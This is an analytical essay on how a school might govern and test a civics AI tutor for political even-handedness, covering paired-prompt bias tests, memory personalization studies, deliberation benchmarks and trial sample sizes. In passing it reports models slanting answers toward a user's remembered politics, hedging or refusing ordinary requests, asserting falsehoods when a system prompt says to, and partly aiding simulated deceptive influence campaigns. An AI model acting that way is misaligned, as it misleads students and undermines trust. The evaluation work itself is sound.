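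The power to amend the document should depend on the clause, because who holds it matters most for the list of commitments. An elected board could adopt P1 only after publishing the wording, hearing objections and perhaps asking a citizens' panel to review it. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make it harder for a narrow majority to rewrite the list after an election. Changes to P1 might also have to wait if an election is less than 90 days away. Subject specialists could update the sources under P2 within days and log the changes publicly, because a recount or a ruling can make them outdated before the next board meeting. The company could fix a prompt that didn't work but could not add a commitment.

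The developer can still change the tutor without editing any of this text, by replacing its model. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5. A school whose tutor depends on a particular model should require similar notice in its contract, and should treat a new model as an amendment to the policy, because it may respond differently to the same text.

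## How each policy would be checked

A school that changes its tutor's model or instructions must check whether the tutor still follows the policy. It can examine what the tutor says, whether the tutor treats students with different politics alike, and what students come to believe, each of which needs its own test. A tutor could give balanced answers to an anonymous tester but slanted ones to a student whose past conversations it remembers. Another could give every student the same balanced answers and still increase a class's support for votes at 16, because the students found the arguments in favour more convincing.

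### Testing what the tutor says

The best-documented check on a model's answers is the paired-prompt test, which Anthropic automated and published in November 2025. The tester writes two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, for example one that favours the Democrats' approach to health care and one that favours the Republicans'. The model answers each separately, and another model, the grader, compares the answers.

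The grader counts a pair as even-handed if both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. It also checks whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether the model refused either request. The final scores are unweighted averages over all the pairs.

Anthropic's set contains 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics and covers nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, requests to evaluate evidence and questions about the model's own opinion. A school could add pairs from its own lessons, such as a request for help with a speech supporting votes at 16 and a request for help with one opposing it.

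In the 2025 test, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, against 94.9% for its predecessor. On 1,350 pairs, that is roughly 23 uneven pairs instead of 69. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The model had also become more even-handed with requests for humorous political stories and, more importantly for a civics teacher, with requests to convince the user of a position.

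The September scores are for the model without a system prompt, whereas the 2025 tests of Claude used the prompt from Anthropic's website, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. The score without that prompt is more relevant to a school, because its tutor will not receive the prompt. A test with the vendor's actual instructions would be better still. The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that tells it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low.

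A model can score high for even-handedness without balancing each answer. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers. When a student asks whether the voting age should be 16, a tutor under the neutrality draft has to present the main positions in a single answer, so the school should also check the score for opposing perspectives.

For some questions, an even-handed pair of answers would be a mistake. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* points out that an accurate model can look biased when the facts on a contested issue favour one side. A school should therefore decide in advance which pairs of answers should be even-handed.

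| The two requests | Neutrality tutor | Promotion tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Make the case for voting at 16 / for keeping the age at 18 | Even | Even |
| Show that fraud changed the 2020 result / that it did not | Uneven | Uneven |
| Should the loser of a fair election concede? / refuse to? | Even | Uneven |
| Should a Republican who lost fairly concede? / a Democrat? | Even | Even |

The last row, which swaps the parties, is the most important one for a promotion policy.

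### Weaknesses of the paired-prompt test

In the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded other models' answers as well as its own. Anthropic therefore had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because most pairs pass and graders will often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. The two models could also miss the same problems, since they learned from much of the same text.

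The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side's answer was clearly better argued. Claude failed these pairs. A school should want the stricter standard, because a student who asks for help with a speech and is only told that the issue is complex is worse off than a classmate who gets a speech.

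*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used models from three developers to grade the same pairs. The share judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the grader, so a vendor could gain about 11 points by choosing the most lenient one. But the three graders agreed on which topics came out worst and which side the answers favoured. A school can therefore use one grader to compare two tutors, but shouldn't rely much on a vendor's claim to have scored 95%. It could also ask people from each party to reread a sample of answers and say whether the answers represent their view fairly, as maximum equal approval requires.

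Anthropic's test mostly covers American politics. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages, and their main grader rated 14.5% of pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and all 11 models favoured the same side, so switching to another vendor would not have solved the problem.

The study also measured where each model's neutral writing fell between its own arguments for and against a position. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. No language shifted the writing in the same direction on every topic, so a school can't apply a single correction for, say, Spanish. A school whose students write in two languages should test the tutor on each topic in both. Part of the difference may come from the translations rather than the languages,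 because all the models received the same translated phrases.

A tutor for world politics needs checking with pairs of legally equivalent conflicts that involve different countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which two Qwen models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. A class studying sanctions or border disputes could easily encounter this inconsistency.

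The wording of a prompt matters even more than its language. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variation in neutral passages arose between differently worded prompts to the same model, in the same language, on the same topic. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, sampled 300 ways of giving a political questionnaire to eight models and found that the phrasing of instructions and the format of answers strongly affected where the models seemed to stand. The published examples of Anthropic's prompts are calm instructions, such as "write a persuasive essay", but a student is more likely to type "why do republicans hate voting??" A school should collect real questions from students, remove names, and write an equally rude version of each from the other political side.

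The paired-prompt test also stops after one answer, while a lesson can include twenty. In Anthropic's April 2026 election tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of single requests, but to 94% and 90% of simulated conversations in which someone tried step by step to run a deceptive influence campaign. The conversations were also a harder task, so length explains only part of the drop.

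To check longer lessons, a school could have another model play a student who keeps pressing for the tutor's opinion, flatters it, or claims that the teacher has allowed an exception. People can then grade the whole transcript. Under a promotion policy, they should also check that the tutor named each commitment it argued for and gave an objection, since its instructions require both.

### Testing how the tutor treats different students

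In November 2026, Princeton CITP published the most realistic test so far of whether a chatbot gives different answers to people with different politics. Between 31 October and 3 November, just before the midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Each participant installed a browser extension that used their own account to send ChatGPT questions about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

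The extension asked ChatGPT every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI rated each answer from –3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory. The repeats show how much ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. If two answers with memory off differ in slant by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6 points, memory accounts for only the extra 0.1.

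Memory added about 0.1 points of difference, or 0.12 standard deviations. On average, it moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for contained a recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. They call the results preliminary.

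The average change was small, but some answers changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated –3. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug costs got an answer rated –1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Memory moved that answer towards the user's side and also made it more balanced, at least on the judges' scale. A school that runs a similar test should check the answers' final ratings as well as the direction of change, and read the worst cases.

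Most tests of political bias would have missed all this because researchers usually send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query a model directly. These requests lack the instructions and tools that the company adds to its consumer product. They also lack the user's history, so the model in effect treats every tester as the same unknown user.

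The difference between an API and a product also complicates a result from October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by the design studio Convovo, which told two models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton figures support OpenAI in that ChatGPT rarely volunteers a choice, but the two tests differed in wording as well as in channel. A student could easily type Convovo's question into a civics tutor, so the tutor should pass both kinds of test.

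Because a school can't ask students to hand over their private accounts, it would have to test the tutor with made-up ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to create two political personas and a neutral one, then tested ChatGPT with each. According to CyberScoop, the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, ran a similar test on Google's AI answers. It compared the answers shown to accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites to those shown in a private browsing window.

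A tutor could be tested with three invented students: one whose earlier essays supported gun control and higher taxes, one whose essays opposed both, and one who had written only about the water cycle. Each would ask the same 40 open questions twice. If the answers differ more between students than between repeats for the same student, the tutor is adapting its politics to the student. Questions about settled facts should be left out of this comparison, because a student who has claimed that an election was stolen ought to see more about the recount than one who hasn't mentioned it.

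Feedback on students' work needs its own test. A teacher could write one essay for voter ID and another against it, giving both the same faults, such as an invented statistic and no reply to the main objection. The tutor should find both faults in each essay and give the essays the same mark. A tutor that praises one essay as passionate but criticizes the other as biased is grading the opinions in them.

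The easiest remedy is to have the tutor remember what a student found difficult but not what the student believes. Cen, a researcher on a large study of chatbots' answers about the 2024 election, recommends starting with a fairly generic answer and adding depth as the conversation continues (Fortune, 2025). That would suit a tutor whose students need to hear the same opening case.

Her colleague Chara Podimata wants such studies repeated at every election. One reason to repeat them is that models change often and researchers usually cannot recover the answers people received earlier (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A school can avoid this problem by saving anonymous transcripts with the date and model version. It should also rerun its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

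### Testing what students come to believe

Even a tutor that passes every test described so far may change students' opinions, and somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard that does not require anyone to choose the right answer. It compares a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced reading. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and take the survey again.

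Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting rules, taxes, energy and AI chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 US adults to one of six models and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The others discussed travel with it, so that the researchers could rule out changes caused merely by using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

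The average shifts on the proposals after these conversations correlated with the shifts in the original polls, on both the political and the AI questions. The travel group showed no such correlation. The six models had similar effects, though participants rated some considerably more enjoyable or accurate than others. A school therefore can't judge a tutor's influence from what students say about it.

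Polarization followed a different pattern. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the ten-minute chatbot conversations, it was practically unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion shrank by 0.13 points in the polls but grew by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the results differed because chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than a human opponent would, but they did not test this.

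Under this standard, a deliberative poll supplies the correct direction for each proposal, although nobody has to choose one beforehand. A chatbot does better on the benchmark if it moves people the same way as the poll. If a poll increased support for ranked-choice voting, a tutor whose students became less supportive would diverge from the standard, however fair its lesson was. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot could sometimes have a better influence than a poll, for example by supplying a fact that the poll's participants never heard. They would investigate large differences one at a time and do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

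The people who run a deliberative poll also choose its reading materials and experts, so a dispute about bias in the tutor can turn into one about bias in the reading materials. Results also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

The correlation can also be high when a tutor consistently pushes students towards one party. Suppose polls raised support for four Democratic proposals by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points, and a tutor raises it by 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The correlation is perfect, but the tutor has moved students a full point further towards the Democrats on every proposal than the polls did. Anyone using the benchmark to check a tutor should compare the sizes of the shifts as well as their order.

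The benchmark is therefore most useful for flagging possible problems with a neutral tutor. If students' views on energy policy shift in much the same way as citizens' views did after balanced discussion, information is a plausible explanation. If they shift the other way, someone should read the transcripts. The benchmark is less useful for checking a promotion policy, because its 65 proposals concern policies and chatbots rather than tolerance or accepting defeat. The Institute for Humane Studies, which runs CivicsMind, helped fund the study.

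### A trial of a promotion policy

To find out whether a promotion policy works, researchers would need to randomise students. The fairest comparison is between a tutor with the promotion instructions and a tutor with the neutrality instructions, using the same model, library, lessons and hours, so that any difference in results comes from the promotion. Researchers should randomise whole classes, since classmates with different tutors would discuss what their tutors had said.

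The main outcome to measure is students' commitment to democratic principles such as tolerance and accepting defeat. Researchers can measure tolerance with the least-liked-group questions. To measure acceptance of defeat, they could ask students to read about a close election with a completed recount and say whether the loser should concede. The survey would randomly vary which party lost, to detect whether students want only the other side to concede. A real decision, such as a vote on whether a club they dislike may use the school hall, would help show whether students mean what they say.

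The trial also has to measure spillover, an unintended change in party or policy preference caused by teaching a democratic commitment. Students would rate both parties and give their views on policies the lessons never mention, such as tax rates, and on policies closer to the lessons' subject, such as voter ID.

A third outcome is whether students can state the other side's case. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test. Students can take the same test by writing the best case for a position they reject. Readers who hold that position would score the writing without knowing which tutor the student had. This guards against a tutor that drills students in the right answers to questions about tolerance without helping them understand their opponents.

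Researchers should publish these outcomes in advance, so that nobody can pick only the flattering ones later. They should survey students before the course, at the end and about six months later, ideally after an election. The last survey matters because in the 2024 experiment by Linegar and colleagues, the gain in election confidence had faded by then. Neither the tutor nor the teacher should run the survey, or students may write what they think will earn a good mark.

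### How many students the trial needs

The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Researchers usually express this as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The number of students in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 2 is needed because both groups' averages are uncertain. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives 16 / 0.01, or 1,600 students in each group.

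Researchers need more students than that because classmates are not independent of one another. They share a teacher and a neighbourhood, and they hear one another's arguments. The intraclass correlation measures the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. If it is 0.1 and classes have 25 students, researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (25 – 1) × 0.1, which is 3.4. This raises the number of students needed in each group from 1,600 to 5,440, or about 218 classes.

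| Effect to find (standard deviations) | Students per group if independent | Students per group in classes of 25 | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 123 | 420 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,360 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 5,440 | 218 |

The top row uses the average effect in Paluck's review of experiments on prejudice. A vendor who planned for that effect could run a trial in a few schools, but it might well miss a smaller effect. By the same arithmetic, Green's trial of lessons on constitutional rights could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.3, so it doesn't rule out a gain of 0.1 in support for civil liberties.

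The survey before the course can reduce the number of students the trial needs. If students' earlier answers explain half of the variation in their later ones, both within and between classes, the number needed per group falls from 5,440 to about 2,700. Students who leave or skip the last survey raise the number again. Even with 2,700 students per group, the trial would need more than 200 classes altogether, which a state or a large developer could manage but most school districts could not.

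Spillover is harder to rule out than to find, because a real change in party preference may not reach significance in a small trial. Researchers need to set a limit in advance, such as 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. If there is no real spillover, a trial using the usual 90% interval needs about 5,800 students in each group to have an 80% chance of passing this test, slightly more than it needs for the main outcome.

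A limit of 0.1 may also be too generous. If students start out evenly divided between two parties and their preferences follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves about 4 in every 100 students from one party to the other. Halving the limit would reduce that to 2 in 100, but the trial would need four times as many students, about 23,000 in each group. No single school could show that its tutor has so little effect on party preference, and no trial can prove that there is no spillover at all.

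### What would count as failure

A neutrality policy fails the check on outputs if the tutor's faults mostly help one side. Suppose two tutors each give uneven answers to 20 of 200 pairs on open questions, so both score 90%. One favours the left in 10 of those pairs and the right in the other 10, which suggests careless answers. The other favours the same side in 18 of the 20. Random faults would produce a split that lopsided about once in 2,500 tests, so that tutor is biased. The policy also fails if the tutor treats a settled fact as an open question, refuses ordinary political questions, or changes its account of an open question to suit a student's politics.

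If the school chose neutrality of effect, any reliable shift in students' opinions counts as a failure. Under other senses of neutrality, a shift is not necessarily a failure, but if opinion moves towards the same party on ten unrelated issues, a school that chose even-handedness has good reason to search the transcripts for missing arguments. Even if an even-handed tutor is unbiased, it fails its purpose unless students learn to state both sides better than they would from ordinary lessons.

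A promotion policy fails if it doesn't strengthen the commitments it is meant to promote. Suppose the school decided beforehand that a gain of less than 0.1 standard deviations would not be worth the controversy. In a trial with 5,440 students per group, an estimated gain of 0.02 would have a 95% confidence interval from about –0.05 to 0.09, and the policy would have failed because the whole interval is below 0.1. An estimate of 0.05, with an interval from –0.02 to 0.12, would be inconclusive because the interval includes gains above 0.1.

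The policy also fails if students become more willing to accept defeat only when the other party loses, or if they get worse at stating their opponents' case, even if the average score for the commitment rises.

Spillover beyond the limit requires more judgement. If a party openly rejects equal citizenship, it may lose support simply because the lesson worked. The untaught policy questions help distinguish this case from ordinary bias. A lesson on equal citizenship gives students no reason to change their minds about tax rates, so if they also move towards one party's tax policy, the tutor is promoting more than its list of commitments.
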